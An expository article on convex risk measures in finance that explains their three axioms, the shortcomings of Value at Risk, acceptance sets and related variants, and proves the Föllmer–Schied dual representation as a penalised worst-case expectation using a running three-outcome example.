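# Convex risk measures and their dual representation as worst-case expectations

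## Uncertain payoffs and the need for a measure of risk

A convex risk measure assigns a number to each uncertain payoff, with a higher number meaning more risk, and satisfies three conditions. If one payoff is at least as good as another in every outcome, its number is no higher (monotonicity). Adding a sure amount of money to a payoff lowers its number by that amount (translation invariance). The number for a weighted average of two payoffs is no higher than the same weighted average of their numbers (convexity), which expresses the idea that spreading money over several ventures should not add risk.

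The central theorem of the subject describes all such rules. When only finitely many outcomes are possible, every convex risk measure can be calculated by imagining an adversary who chooses the probabilities of the outcomes to maximize the expected loss minus a penalty that depends on those probabilities. The risk of a payoff is this maximum. Föllmer and Schied (2002) proved the theorem in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, while studying how much capital a financial position needs. Very similar mathematics had already appeared in statistics, insurance and economics.

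### Outcomes, positions and probabilities

The outcome space Ω is the set of things that may happen. For a farmer deciding what to plant, it might contain a wet summer, a dry summer and a drought. A position X gives a payoff for each outcome, so with three outcomes it is a list of three numbers. We add positions and scale them outcome by outcome, and a sure amount of money is a position with the same payoff in every outcome.

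Higher values of the payoff X are better. The loss is −X, so a payoff of −4 is a loss of 4, and a payoff of 2 is a loss of −2. A risk measure ρ assigns each position a number, which is higher for worse positions. Other conventions are also used. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) treats the uncertain quantity as a cost, which reverses the signs, and some economists use −ρ and call it a utility.

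A probability distribution assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers add up to 1. The example used throughout has three outcomes, and the decision-maker starts from the reference distribution P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under P, the position X = (2, 0, −4) gains 2 with probability 0.5, breaks even with probability 0.3, and loses 4 with probability 0.2. P is one of infinitely many distributions on these three outcomes. Together, these distributions form the simplex, which is a line segment for two outcomes, because the first probability fixes the second, and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle makes one outcome certain, and P lies in the interior.

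The expectation of a position is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here

E_P[X] = 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.2,

so the expected loss, E_P[−X], is −0.2. Under a gloomier distribution Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) the expected loss of the same position is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 1. Only the weights have changed.

A set is convex when the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. The simplex is convex: halfway between P and Q lies (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is again a distribution. The set that holds P and Q and nothing else is not. A function f is convex when its value at a blend is at most the blend of its values,

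f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The function x² is convex. At 1, halfway between 0 and 2, its value is 1, which is less than 2, the average of its values at 0 and 2. The absolute value |x| is also convex, and it equals the larger of the two straight-line functions x and −x. More generally, the maximum at each point of any collection of straight-line functions is a convex function, a fact on which the theory relies heavily.

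The supremum of a set of numbers is the least number that no member of the set exceeds. For a finite set this is the largest member, but an infinite set may not have one. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on have the supremum 1, which is not among them. The infimum is the greatest number that no member falls below. In the running example, the expected loss E_Q[−X], taken over every Q in the simplex, has the supremum 4, and the adversary reaches it at the corner (0, 0, 1), where the bad outcome is certain. If the adversary had to give every outcome positive probability, the expected loss could get arbitrarily close to 4 without reaching it, and the supremum would still be 4.

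### What an average leaves out

To choose between positions, or decide whether one is safe enough, we need to reduce each list of payoffs to a single number. The expected loss is one such number, but it does not show how large the possible losses are. For X it is −0.2, a small gain on average, even though X loses 4 one time in five. A sure payoff of 0.2 has the same expected loss, and so does the position (20, 0, −49), which loses 49 one time in five. The average offsets losses in the third outcome with gains in the first, but only one outcome will happen, and if it is the third, the holder has no gain to offset the loss.

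Someone who could hold X a thousand times, with independent results, would expect a total gain of 200 with a standard deviation of about 72, and would end with a loss only about three times in a thousand. Rockafellar accepts averages for long-run operations like this, where ups and downs cancel, but calls it "generally ridiculous" to ask only that a requirement hold on average when the concern is the safety of a building or the avoidance of bankruptcy. A trader whose whole capital is 3 can be ruined in the first round and be unable to play the other 999.

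At the other extreme, one can measure risk by the largest loss that any outcome brings, which for X is 4. Schied (2006), in *Risk measures and robust optimization problems*, calls this the most conservative measure of risk, because it is never exceeded by another measure that is monotone and translation invariant and gives zero risk to the position that pays nothing. It ignores probabilities, so it equals 4 whether the bad outcome has one chance in five or one in a million. As Rockafellar points out, engineers who insisted on a structure that survives every conceivable storm or earthquake might find that no available design qualifies.

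### Value at Risk

Banks settled on something in between. Value at Risk at level γ is the smallest sure amount that, once added to the position, brings the probability of a loss down to γ or less:

VaR_γ(X) = inf{ m : P[X + m < 0] ≤ γ }.

In the running example with γ = 0.05, any addition below 4 still leaves a loss in the third outcome, whose probability of 0.2 exceeds γ. With an addition of 4, no outcome ends in a loss, so the Value at Risk is 4. If γ = 0.2 instead, a loss in the third outcome alone is within the tolerance, so the position needs no addition. The holder cannot withdraw anything either, because the second outcome would then also end in a loss and the probability of a loss would rise to 0.5. The Value at Risk is therefore 0.

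Value at Risk is easy to explain and is expressed in units of money. Heath, in the seminar abstract *Coherent Measures of Risk*, described it as the principal tool then in use for measuring risk, and Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, still called it the industry standard. Both also list serious faults. Value at Risk can discourage diversification. It also depends on how often the position loses, but not on the size of losses beyond the threshold. In the example, if the third payoff changes from −4 to −400, the Value at Risk at level 0.2 stays at 0, while the expected loss rises from −0.2 to 79. Rockafellar objects to limits on the probability of failure for the same reason, because they do not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster.

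Data about extreme losses are scarce, so a statistician may well prefer a risk measure that a few outliers cannot move. Föllmer and Weber report that Kou and Peng proposed returning to Value at Risk for this kind of reason, even though it meant giving up convexity. Convex measures that depend only on the distribution of payoffs are sensitive to extreme losses, and their advocates consider this sensitivity desirable.

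A deeper difficulty is that both the average and Value at Risk take P as given. Suppose that the true probabilities in the running example are (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), a shift of five percentage points from the best outcome to the worst. The expected loss rises from −0.2 to 0.1, turning an average gain into an average loss, and Value at Risk at level 0.2 rises from 0 to 4. Few people could claim to know the chance of a bad year to within five points. The Turner Review, a British regulatory report of 2009 on the banking crisis, criticized excessive reliance on a single probabilistic model. Föllmer and Weber connect this criticism with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities are unavailable or do not even make sense. One way to account for this problem is to let an adversary choose other distributions.

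### Risk as a capital requirement

The definition of Value at Risk contains an idea that works far more generally. It asks for the least sure amount that makes a position acceptable, where "acceptable" happens to mean that the probability of a loss is at most γ. Any other standard could stand in its place. Let A be the set of positions that some authority, such as a bank supervisor or a firm's own risk committee, is willing to accept. Then

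ρ(X) = inf{ m : X + m ∈ A }

is the capital that the holder must set aside. Applied to the running example, four standards give these results:

| A position is acceptable if | ρ(X) | Position after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| its expected payoff under P is at least 0 | −0.2 | (1.8, −0.2, −4.2) |
| it loses with probability at most 0.2 | 0 | (2, 0, −4) |
| it loses with probability at most 0.05 | 4 | (6, 4, 0) |
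| it never loses | 4 | (6, 4, 0) |

A negative number means that the holder could withdraw money and the position would still be acceptable. The expected loss, Value at Risk and the largest loss are all capital requirements, but they use different standards for what is tolerable. Conversely, a risk measure defines an acceptance set, which consists of the positions whose risk is at most zero and which therefore need no further capital. Föllmer and Schied show that for a convex risk measure, the capital requirement computed from this set equals the original measure, so the set and the measure determine each other.

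Two conventions make it exact to read ρ(X) as required capital. First, a position with zero payoff needs no capital, so ρ(0) = 0. Under that condition, Föllmer and Schied compare ρ(X) to a margin requirement, the deposit a trader must lodge before taking a position. Second, Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, follow the usual practice of stating every payoff in today's money, so that one unit of capital offsets one unit of loss. This accounts for the interest that capital earns between today, when the holder sets it aside, and the date of the payoff. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, for example, a reserve of 4 grows to 4.2.

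Because the number is an amount of money (or of whatever else the payoffs are measured in), people can compare it with other amounts. A bank, for example, can weigh the capital that a trade ties up against the profit it expects from the trade. Rockafellar also recommends these measures outside finance, for setting safety margins in the design of facilities that must withstand storms, floods and earthquakes.

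### How the theory developed

Föllmer and Knispel trace part of the mathematics to robust statistics, which studies methods that still work when the assumed distribution is only roughly right. In *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, Huber and Strassen (1973) considered how to decide between two hypotheses that are each known only approximately. They represented each hypothesis by a set of distributions and looked for the test that does best in the worst case. Huber later gave axioms for what *Robust Statistics* (1981) calls upper expectations, and proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, each of these is the largest expectation over some set of distributions. In insurance, Deprez and Gerber studied convex rules for setting premiums, which are convex risk measures with a change of sign, but they did not represent these rules as worst-case expectations.

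Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) began the financial theory in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have and called a measure coherent if it has all four. They also examined the margin rules of exchanges and regulators, and methods of the Value at Risk type. A coherent measure is a convex risk measure that also scales, so doubling a position doubles its risk. On a finite outcome space, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions, which is Huber's result in a new setting.

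The scaling property soon looked too strong. An investor can usually sell a thousand shares at today's price but not a tenth of the company, so the larger holding is riskier than its size alone would suggest. Heath, who had co-written the 1999 paper, dropped the property in work published in 2000. Föllmer and Schied dropped it independently, as did Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, whose *Putting order in risk measures* (2002) also linked the new measures to pricing rules. Föllmer and Schied had a further reason. If the holder may invest the supporting capital in risky assets, but only within limits such as a cap on the amount of each asset, even a measure that starts out coherent can lose the scaling property, though it remains convex.

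This change introduced the penalty. In the coherent theory, the adversary can either use a distribution without penalty or not use it at all. A penalty allows for degrees in between. *Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) interprets the distributions as possible models of the world, which the decision-maker takes less seriously the larger their penalty.

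## The three axioms and what each one rules out

A function ρ that assigns a real number to every position on the outcome space Ω is a convex risk measure if it satisfies three axioms for all positions X and Y:

- Monotonicity: if X(ω) ≤ Y(ω) in every outcome ω, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m for every sure amount m, positive or negative.
- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

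Many authors call translation invariance "cash invariance" or "cash additivity". None of the axioms follows from the other two, because for each axiom there is a familiar rule that breaks it and satisfies the rest:

| Rule | Monotone | Translation invariant | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss plus one standard deviation | no | yes | yes |
| Average loss, with every gain counted as zero | yes | no | yes |
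| Value at Risk | yes | yes | not in general |

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is a weak requirement. It applies only when one position pays at least as much as another in every outcome, so it does not rank (2, 0, −4) against (1, 1, −3). It still rules out standard deviation, a very common measure of risk.

Suppose a rule measures risk as expected loss plus one standard deviation. A free lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected loss of −0.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so its measured risk is 0.2. Holding nothing has a risk of 0. The ticket therefore counts as riskier than holding nothing, although it cannot lose money, and a supervisor who applied the rule would require its owner to hold capital of 0.2.

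The rule fails because the standard deviation counts deviations above the average as well as below it. If a payoff lies more than one standard deviation above the average, a small increase in it adds more to the standard deviation than to the average, so the measured risk goes up. One repair is to count only deviations below the average. For the ticket, this replaces 0.3 with √(0.9 × 0.1²), or about 0.095, and the measured risk falls to about −0.005. The repaired rule satisfies all three axioms.

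### Translation invariance and its sign

Translation invariance lets us read ρ(X) as an amount of capital, because adding exactly ρ(X) to the position brings its risk to ρ(X) − ρ(X) = 0. The average loss with gains counted as zero lacks this property. For the running example X = (2, 0, −4), it is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. After the holder adds 0.8, the third outcome is still a loss of 3.2, so the average loss is 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64. It reaches zero only when the holder has added 4.

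The axiom is more demanding as a statement about preferences. Adding the same sure amount to two positions never changes which is riskier, so a household with savings of 100,000 and one with savings of 5,000 must take the same view of a gamble that might lose 4,000. Many people would find it reasonable for the richer household to worry less.

The minus sign in ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m is needed for consistency with monotonicity. For positive m, a sure payoff of m is better than a payoff of 0, so monotonicity requires ρ(m) ≤ ρ(0). With a plus sign, ρ(m) = ρ(0) + m > ρ(0), so no function could satisfy both axioms. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) pairs monotonicity with the plus sign in its definition of a convex risk measure. The dual representation that follows has the right sign, because E_p[−(Z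 + c)] = E_p[−Z] − c, so only the definition needs correcting.

A plus sign in cash additivity is correct when X stands for a loss and the measure increases with X. Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues (2026), in *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications*, call this the "actuarial" convention. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) also uses a plus sign. Readers moving between papers need to check the direction of monotonicity before using a formula.

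### Convexity

An investor who spends a fraction λ of a budget on a strategy that yields X, and the rest on one that yields Y, gets λX + (1 − λ)Y. Convexity requires that this combined position need no more capital than the average of the capital requirements for X and Y, weighted by λ and 1 − λ.

Value at Risk can violate convexity. Consider two loans of size 1 whose borrowers default independently, each with probability 4 per cent. Ignoring interest, each loan pays 0 if the borrower repays and −1 if the borrower defaults. At the 5 per cent level, either loan on its own has a Value at Risk of 0, because the probability of a loss is within the tolerance. If the lender instead puts half the money into each loan, both borrowers repay with probability 0.96² = 0.9216, so the probability of some loss is 7.84 per cent, which exceeds the tolerance. Adding 0.5 covers a single default, so a loss remains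 only if both borrowers default, which has probability 0.16 per cent. The Value at Risk of the even split is therefore 0.5, which is greater than the average of the two separate values, 0.

A lender minimizing Value at Risk would put everything into one loan, raising the chance of losing the whole sum from 0.16 per cent to 4 per cent.

Föllmer and Weber note that Value at Risk is convex at any level up to one half when all the positions under consideration have a joint normal distribution. In that case it equals the expected loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Loans usually bring a small gain and occasionally a large loss, so they do not follow a normal distribution, and convexity can fail for them.

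### Three consequences

The first consequence is a limit on how fast the risk can change. Let d be the largest difference between the payoffs of X and Y in any outcome. Then X is at least Y − d everywhere, and monotonicity and translation invariance give

ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y − d) = ρ(Y) + d.

Exchanging X and Y gives the same inequality in the other direction, so ρ(X) and ρ(Y) differ by at most d. An accountant who misstates each payoff by at most 0.1 cannot change the capital requirement by more than 0.1. This bound does not cover errors in probabilities. Value at Risk satisfies it too, even though it jumped from 0 to 4 after a small shift in the probabilities.

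The second consequence is that a weaker-looking statement about diversification is enough to give convexity. A risk measure is quasi-convex if a blend is never riskier than the riskier of its two ingredients:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ max{ρ(X), ρ(Y)}.

Suppose that ρ is quasi-convex and translation invariant. Add ρ(X) to X and ρ(Y) to Y, so that each of the new positions has risk zero. By quasi-convexity, their blend has risk at most zero. But this blend is λX + (1 − λ)Y plus the sure amount λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), so translation invariance gives

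ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) − [λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y)] ≤ 0,

which is convexity. Anyone who accepts translation invariance and believes that blending two positions cannot produce something worse than both must therefore accept the full axiom.

Thirdly, translation invariance explains why a convex risk measure and its acceptance set A determine each other. Starting from ρ, it gives

inf{ m : X + m ∈ A } = inf{ m : ρ(X) − m ≤ 0 } = ρ(X).

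Conversely, Föllmer and Schied show that the formula produces a convex risk measure from any set A that meets certain conditions. A must be convex and contain at least one position. It must also contain every position that pays at least as much, in every outcome, as one of its members. Finally, the capital requirement of the zero position must not be minus infinity, which rules out a supervisor who accepts everything. The acceptance set of the resulting measure is A itself if A includes its own boundary. Otherwise it can be larger. If a supervisor accepts only positions with a strictly positive expected payoff, for instance, the formula gives the expected loss, whose acceptance set also contains positions that break even on average.

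Acceptance sets show where Value at Risk fails to be convex. In the running example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). At level 0.2, an acceptable position can lose money only in the third outcome, so the acceptance set consists of all positions whose first two payoffs are nonnegative. This set is convex, and so is Value at Risk at that level. At level 0.3, an acceptable position can lose money in the second outcome or the third, but not both. The positions (0, −2, 0) and (0, 0, −2) are acceptable, but their midpoint (0, −1, −1) is not, because it loses money with probability 0.5. Value at Risk is therefore not convex at level 0.3.

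### Coherent and convex measures

Coherent measures also have the scaling property, or positive homogeneity: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for every k ≥ 0. In combination with convexity it yields subadditivity,

ρ(X + Y) = 2ρ(½X + ½Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y),

which is how Artzner and colleagues originally expressed the benefit of diversification. Föllmer and Schied describe its practical attraction. A firm can give each trading desk its own risk limit, and the risk of the whole firm cannot exceed the sum of the limits.

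Homogeneity also has a less attractive consequence. If a position is acceptable, so is every multiple of it, however large. Restrictions on trading show why this can fail. Suppose that a supervisor requires capital equal to the largest loss, which is a coherent measure, but lets the firm hedge first. The hedge is a contract H = (−1, 0, 2) that costs nothing to enter, pays 2 in the bad outcome and takes 1 in the good one. The firm may hold at most one unit. For three sizes of the running example, the best the firm can do is to hold the full unit:

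| Position | After one unit of the hedge | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| ½X = (1, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| X = (2, 0, −4) | (1, 0, −2) | 2 |
| 2X = (4, 0, −8) | (3, 0, −6) | 6 |

Half of X needs no capital, X needs 2, and 2X needs 6, three times as much as X. If the firm could buy as many units as it liked, two would remove all the risk of X and four would do the same for 2X, so the capital requirement would again scale with the size of the position. Föllmer and Weber state that, in general, homogeneity can fail when the permitted hedges form a convex set that the firm cannot scale up without limit.

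In this example, two desks that each hold X and count on the same unit of hedge would each report a requirement of 2, but the firm needs 6. Without coherence, separate limits on desks do not guarantee a limit on the total. For a convex measure with ρ(0) = 0, the requirement can grow faster than the position but never more slowly. If k is at least 1, then X is a blend of kX, with weight 1/k, and the zero position, so convexity gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(kX)/k.

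The liquidity argument, that nobody can sell a very large holding at today's price, is easier to answer. Because selling more shares lowers the price further, two million shares pay less than twice as much as one million. A coherent measure can handle both holdings if the modeller includes this price effect in the payoffs. This reply works well when the modeller knows how far prices would fall, but it does not answer the hedging example, where the payoffs of 2X are exactly twice those of X.

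Föllmer and Weber give another reason to drop homogeneity. A supervisor might accept a position when its expected utility exceeds some threshold. If each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the resulting measure is convex but not coherent.

### Uncertain interest rates

Critics have also attacked translation invariance, which relies on the practice of stating every payoff in today's money. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, object that this practice hides a risk when the interest rate is uncertain. They propose a weaker axiom, cash-subadditivity:

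ρ(X + m) ≥ ρ(X) − m for every m ≥ 0.

An extra payment of m at the later date may reduce today's requirement by less than m, but not by more.

In one example, a regulator knows only that the discount factor, today's value of one unit paid later, lies between two bounds, say 0.90 and 0.98. A cautious regulator discounts gains at 0.90 and losses at 0.98, since this is the worst case for the holder. If the regulator then measures the largest loss, which is 4 for X, the requirement is 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. Each of the first four units that the holder adds to the later payoff reduces the requirement by 0.98, and each unit after that reduces it by 0.90. The average loss with gains counted as zero also satisfies the weaker axiom. Discounted at the risk-free rate, this average is the price of a put option that covers the firm's losses. Jarrow proposed this price in 2002 as a measure of insolvency risk.

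The objection is serious for long contracts in currencies without a deep bond market. If investors can buy a bond that pays one unit on the relevant date, the regulator can calculate the reserve needed on that date and multiply it by the bond's price. El Karoui and Ravanelli accept this method but point out that it requires such a bond.

Most of the theory holds even without the bond. El Karoui and Ravanelli show that a convex cash-subadditive measure still has a worst-case form. The adversary now chooses a discount factor c between 0 and 1 as well as a distribution Q, and maximizes c E_Q[−X] minus a penalty that depends on both. They also recover translation invariance by adding one outcome to Ω, which can be thought of as a default by the party that owes the payoff. On the larger space, a position that pays X in the original outcomes and a fixed amount x in the new one has risk ρ(X − x)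 − x. This new measure satisfies all three axioms and agrees with ρ on positions that pay nothing in the added outcome. A theorem about convex risk measures on finite spaces therefore covers the cash-subadditive ones as well.

### Quasi-convex measures

Without translation invariance, quasi-convexity no longer implies convexity, and one has to decide which of them expresses the value of diversification. Suppose a holder's capital requirement is the largest loss, but a public fund pays half of the part above 1. The holder of X = (2, 0, −4) then pays 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and someone who holds nothing pays 0. An equal mix of the two positions is ½X, whose largest loss is 2, so its holder pays 1.5. Convexity fails because this is more than 1.25, the average of 2.5 and 0. Still, it would be hard to say that diversification has made things worse, because 1.5 is well below 2.5. The holder's payment is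 quasi-convex, since it never falls when the largest loss rises.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2008) developed the theory of quasi-convex cash-subadditive measures in *Risk Measures*. Maggis (2011) came to the subject in *On quasiconvex conditional maps* through another example, the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person values as highly as an uncertain payoff. The negative of the certainty equivalent is generally quasi-convex but not convex.

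Centrone and colleagues argue that convexity and translation invariance can both be too strict in markets with trading costs, illiquidity or prices that do not scale with quantity. They use a dual representation from earlier work, which holds for monotone, quasi-convex measures under a continuity condition:

ρ(X) = sup over Q of R(E_Q[−X], Q), where R(t, Q) = inf{ ρ(Y) : E_Q[−Y] = t }.

The adversary still chooses a distribution Q. For a convex risk measure, R(t, Q) is t − α(Q), the expected loss t minus a penalty that depends only on Q. In the quasi-convex case, the effect of choosing Q can depend on the expected loss in a more complicated way, so the penalty is harder to specify.

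Centrone and colleagues add uncertainty about the payoffs themselves. They replace X with a set of positions that might be the true one, and take the highest risk in that set. If every position in the set for a blend of X and Y is already in the set for X or the set for Y, the resulting measure is quasi-convex even when the initial measure is only monotone. Even Value at Risk would become quasi-convex with such sets. But the condition is hard to meet. Suppose that each payoff could be wrong by up to 1, and consider the sure payoffs 0 and 10. The set for their midpoint, 5, includes 5.5, which is in neither the set for 0 nor the set for 10. Centrone and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that this natural way of describing errors fails the condition. Sets of this kind do preserve quasi-convexity if the initial measure already has it.

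Ferrari, Laeven and colleagues (2026), in *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures*, give up translation invariance but keep convexity, partly because quasi-convexity can be lost when one evaluates risk in two steps, and partly because it does not generally give a penalty that one can subtract. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity*, drop even quasi-convexity. They prove that any cash-subadditive measure is the lower envelope of a family of quasi-convex ones, meaning that it gives each position the lowest value that any member of the family assigns. In the running example, Value at Risk at level 0.3 is the smaller of two convex measures. One is the larger of the losses in the first and second outcomes, and the other is the larger of the losses in the first and third, so a bank subject to Value at Risk can in effect pick the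 more lenient of the two for each position separately.

### Sensitivity to extreme data

Convexity also conflicts with robustness, a property statisticians value. Under Hampel's 1971 definition, a statistic is robust if moving a very small amount of probability, however far, changes it only slightly. Suppose a clerk records a loss of 10,000 instead of 0 in one of a thousand results. The average loss rises by 10, while Value at Risk at the 5 per cent level hardly moves because it depends on roughly the fiftieth-worst result. Value at Risk also requires less data than convex alternatives and is easier to check against later results, which helps explain why banks still use it.

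The conflict is unavoidable for measures that depend only on the distribution of payoffs. Suppose there are twenty equally likely outcomes, and a measure with ρ(0) = 0 assigns zero risk to any loss confined to one of them, as Value at Risk does at the 5 per cent level. Consider twenty positions, each of which loses 20 in a different outcome and pays nothing otherwise. Each has zero risk, so convexity would give their average a risk of at most 0. But the average loses 1 in every outcome, so translation invariance requires a risk of exactly 1. The same argument works for any number of equally likely outcomes, so a convex measure of this kind must assign positive risk to a sufficiently large loss, however rare. Beyond that point, the risk grows at least in proportion to the loss and has no upper limit.

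Föllmer and Weber describe a way to make the choice less strict. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle replaced Hampel's yes-or-no definition with an index of robustness between 0 and 1, using a distance between distributions that accounts for extreme losses. Some convex measures reach the maximum of 1, including average value at risk, which averages the worst losses. Their estimates are as stable as those of a convex measure can be, but the clerk's error would still change them. A supervisor whose main concern is ruin therefore has reason to check the extreme records carefully, since the capital is meant to cover a genuine loss of 10,000.

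## The representation theorem on a finite outcome space

None of the three axioms involves a probability, so a supervisor could check them knowing only what each position pays in each outcome. Yet on a finite outcome space they guarantee that the risk measure has the worst-case form with an adversary and a penalty.

Föllmer and Schied state the result as Theorem 5 of their 2002 paper. Let Ω be finite, and let ρ assign a real number to every position on Ω. Then ρ is a convex risk measure if and only if there is a penalty function α, whose values are real numbers or +∞, such that

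ρ(X) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−X] − α(Q) } for every position X.

Here Q ranges over all distributions on Ω. The penalty satisfies α(Q) ≥ −ρ(0) for every Q, and one can choose it to be convex and lower semicontinuous.

The adversary cannot use a distribution with an infinite penalty. At least one distribution must have a finite penalty, since otherwise the supremum would be −∞. Lower semicontinuity means that if a sequence of distributions converges to Q and each has a penalty of at most c, then Q also has a penalty of at most c, so the penalty cannot jump upwards at a limit.

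The lower bound on α comes from the position X = 0, which pays nothing. Substituting it into the formula gives ρ(0) = sup{−α(Q)}, so the infimum of the penalties is −ρ(0). Under the usual convention ρ(0) = 0, this infimum is zero, so no penalty is negative and some distributions have penalties equal or arbitrarily close to zero. Rudloff (2007), in *Convex Hedging in Incomplete Markets*, makes this part of the definition of a penalty function.

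### From a penalty to a risk measure

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose that the formula holds for some α. For a fixed Q with a finite penalty, consider the function

f_Q(X) = E_Q[−X] − α(Q).

If X pays no more than Y in any outcome, then f_Q(X) ≥ f_Q(Y), because the probabilities are nonnegative. Adding a sure amount m to X lowers f_Q(X) by m, because the probabilities add up to 1. Both properties carry over to the supremum over Q. For convexity, note that f_Q takes the average of its values on a blend:

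f_Q(λX + (1 − λ)Y) = λf_Q(X) + (1 − λ)f_Q(Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y).

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so it is also an upper bound for the supremum of the left-hand side, which is ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y).

### From a risk measure to a penalty

Now suppose that ρ satisfies the three axioms. We have to find a penalty that makes the formula true. If it is true, then E_Q[−X] − α(Q) never exceeds ρ(X), so α(Q) must be at least E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) for every position X. The smallest penalty that meets this requirement is

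α(Q) = sup over X of { E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) }.

This function is called the conjugate of ρ, or its Fenchel–Legendre transform. With this choice, the adversary can never achieve more than ρ(X). The remaining step is to show that the adversary can achieve ρ(X).

It helps to rewrite α in terms of the acceptance set A, the set of positions whose risk is at most zero:

α(Q) = sup over X in A of E_Q[−X].

The penalty for Q is the largest expected loss under Q among all acceptable positions. If X is in A, then ρ(X) ≤ 0, so its expected loss under Q is at most E_Q[−X] − ρ(X), which is at most α(Q). Conversely, for any position X, translation invariance implies that X + ρ(X) has zero risk and so belongs to A. Its expected loss under Q is E_Q[−X] − ρ(X), so every value in the first supremum is the expected loss of some acceptable position.

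The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Fix a position Y, let s be the supremum over Q of E_Q[−Y] − α(Q), and suppose that ρ(Y) > s. Choose m strictly between s and ρ(Y). The position Y + m has risk ρ(Y) − m > 0, so it is not acceptable.

With n outcomes, positions are points in n-dimensional space. The acceptance set A is convex. It is also closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary, because small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in risk. A hyperplane (a line in the plane, or an ordinary plane in three dimensions) can separate such a set from any point outside it. One way to construct it is to find the point of A nearest to Y + m and take a hyperplane perpendicular to the segment between the two. In algebraic terms, there are coefficients c(ω), one for each outcome, such that the linear function

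ℓ(X) = sum over ω of c(ω)X(ω)

has a supremum over A that is strictly less than ℓ(Y + m).

So far the coefficients could have any sign. Monotonicity settles this. Consider a position that pays k ≥ 0 in a single outcome ω and nothing elsewhere. It is at least as good as nothing, so its risk is at most ρ(0), and adding the sure amount ρ(0) makes it acceptable. The value of ℓ at the resulting position is

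k c(ω) + ρ(0)ℓ(1),

where ℓ(1) is the sum of the coefficients. This value must stay below ℓ(Y + m) however large k is, so c(ω) cannot be positive. (In the printed proof the constant term lacks the factor ℓ(1), a slip that does no harm.)

All the coefficients are therefore zero or negative. They cannot all be zero, because then ℓ would not separate anything, so we can divide them by a positive number to make their sum −1. The numbers Q(ω) = −c(ω) are then nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and ℓ(X) is the expected loss E_Q[−X].

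For this Q, the separation of Y + m from A becomes

α(Q) < E_Q[−(Y + m)] = E_Q[−Y] − m.

Hence m < E_Q[−Y] − α(Q) ≤ s, which contradicts our choice of m > s. Therefore ρ(Y) ≤ s, and the formula holds.

The penalty α we constructed is convex and lower semicontinuous. For each fixed X, E_Q[−X] − ρ(X) is an affine function of Q, and α is convex because it is the supremum of these functions. If α(Q) > c for some number c, then one of these functions exceeds c at Q and, by continuity, at every distribution close enough to Q. The set of distributions with penalty at most c is therefore closed for every c, so α is lower semicontinuous.

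### What each axiom contributes

Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2004), in *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, prove the theorem in a way that separates the roles of the axioms more clearly. (They treat X as a cost, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.) Their starting point is the Fenchel–Moreau theorem of convex analysis, by which a lower semicontinuous convex function is the supremum of the straight-line functions that lie below it. On a finite space this applies to every real-valued convex function. Convexity alone therefore gives

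ρ(X) = sup over w of { −sum of w(ω)X(ω) − ρ*(w) },

where w is any list of weights, possibly negative and with any total, and ρ* is the conjugate of ρ extended to such lists. Monotonicity makes ρ*(w) infinite if any weight is negative. Translation invariance makes it infinite unless the weights add up to 1. To see this, let W be the total of the weights and add a sure amount a to some position. The weighted loss falls by aW and the risk falls by a, so their difference changes by a(1 − W). If W is not 1, choosing a large enough, with the right sign, makes this as big as we like.

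Rules that break one axiom show the same thing. Expected loss plus one standard deviation, which is not monotone, gave the free lottery ticket a risk of 0.2 by putting a weight of 1.2 on winning nothing and −0.2 on winning the prize. The weights add up to 1, but the negative one makes a gain of 1 count as a loss of 0.2. With only these two outcomes, the rule becomes monotone if it adds at most a third of the standard deviation. Ruszczyński and Shapiro show that the permissible fraction is very small when there are many outcomes, and that no positive fraction works if some events have arbitrarily small probability.

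The average loss with gains counted as zero is not translation invariant. Its weights lie between 0 and P(ω), so their total can be less than 1. In the running example, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and X = (2, 0, −4), the adversary puts a weight of 0 on the first outcome and 0.2 on the third, which gives an average loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The missing weight corresponds to the discount factor that El Karoui and Ravanelli let the adversary choose.

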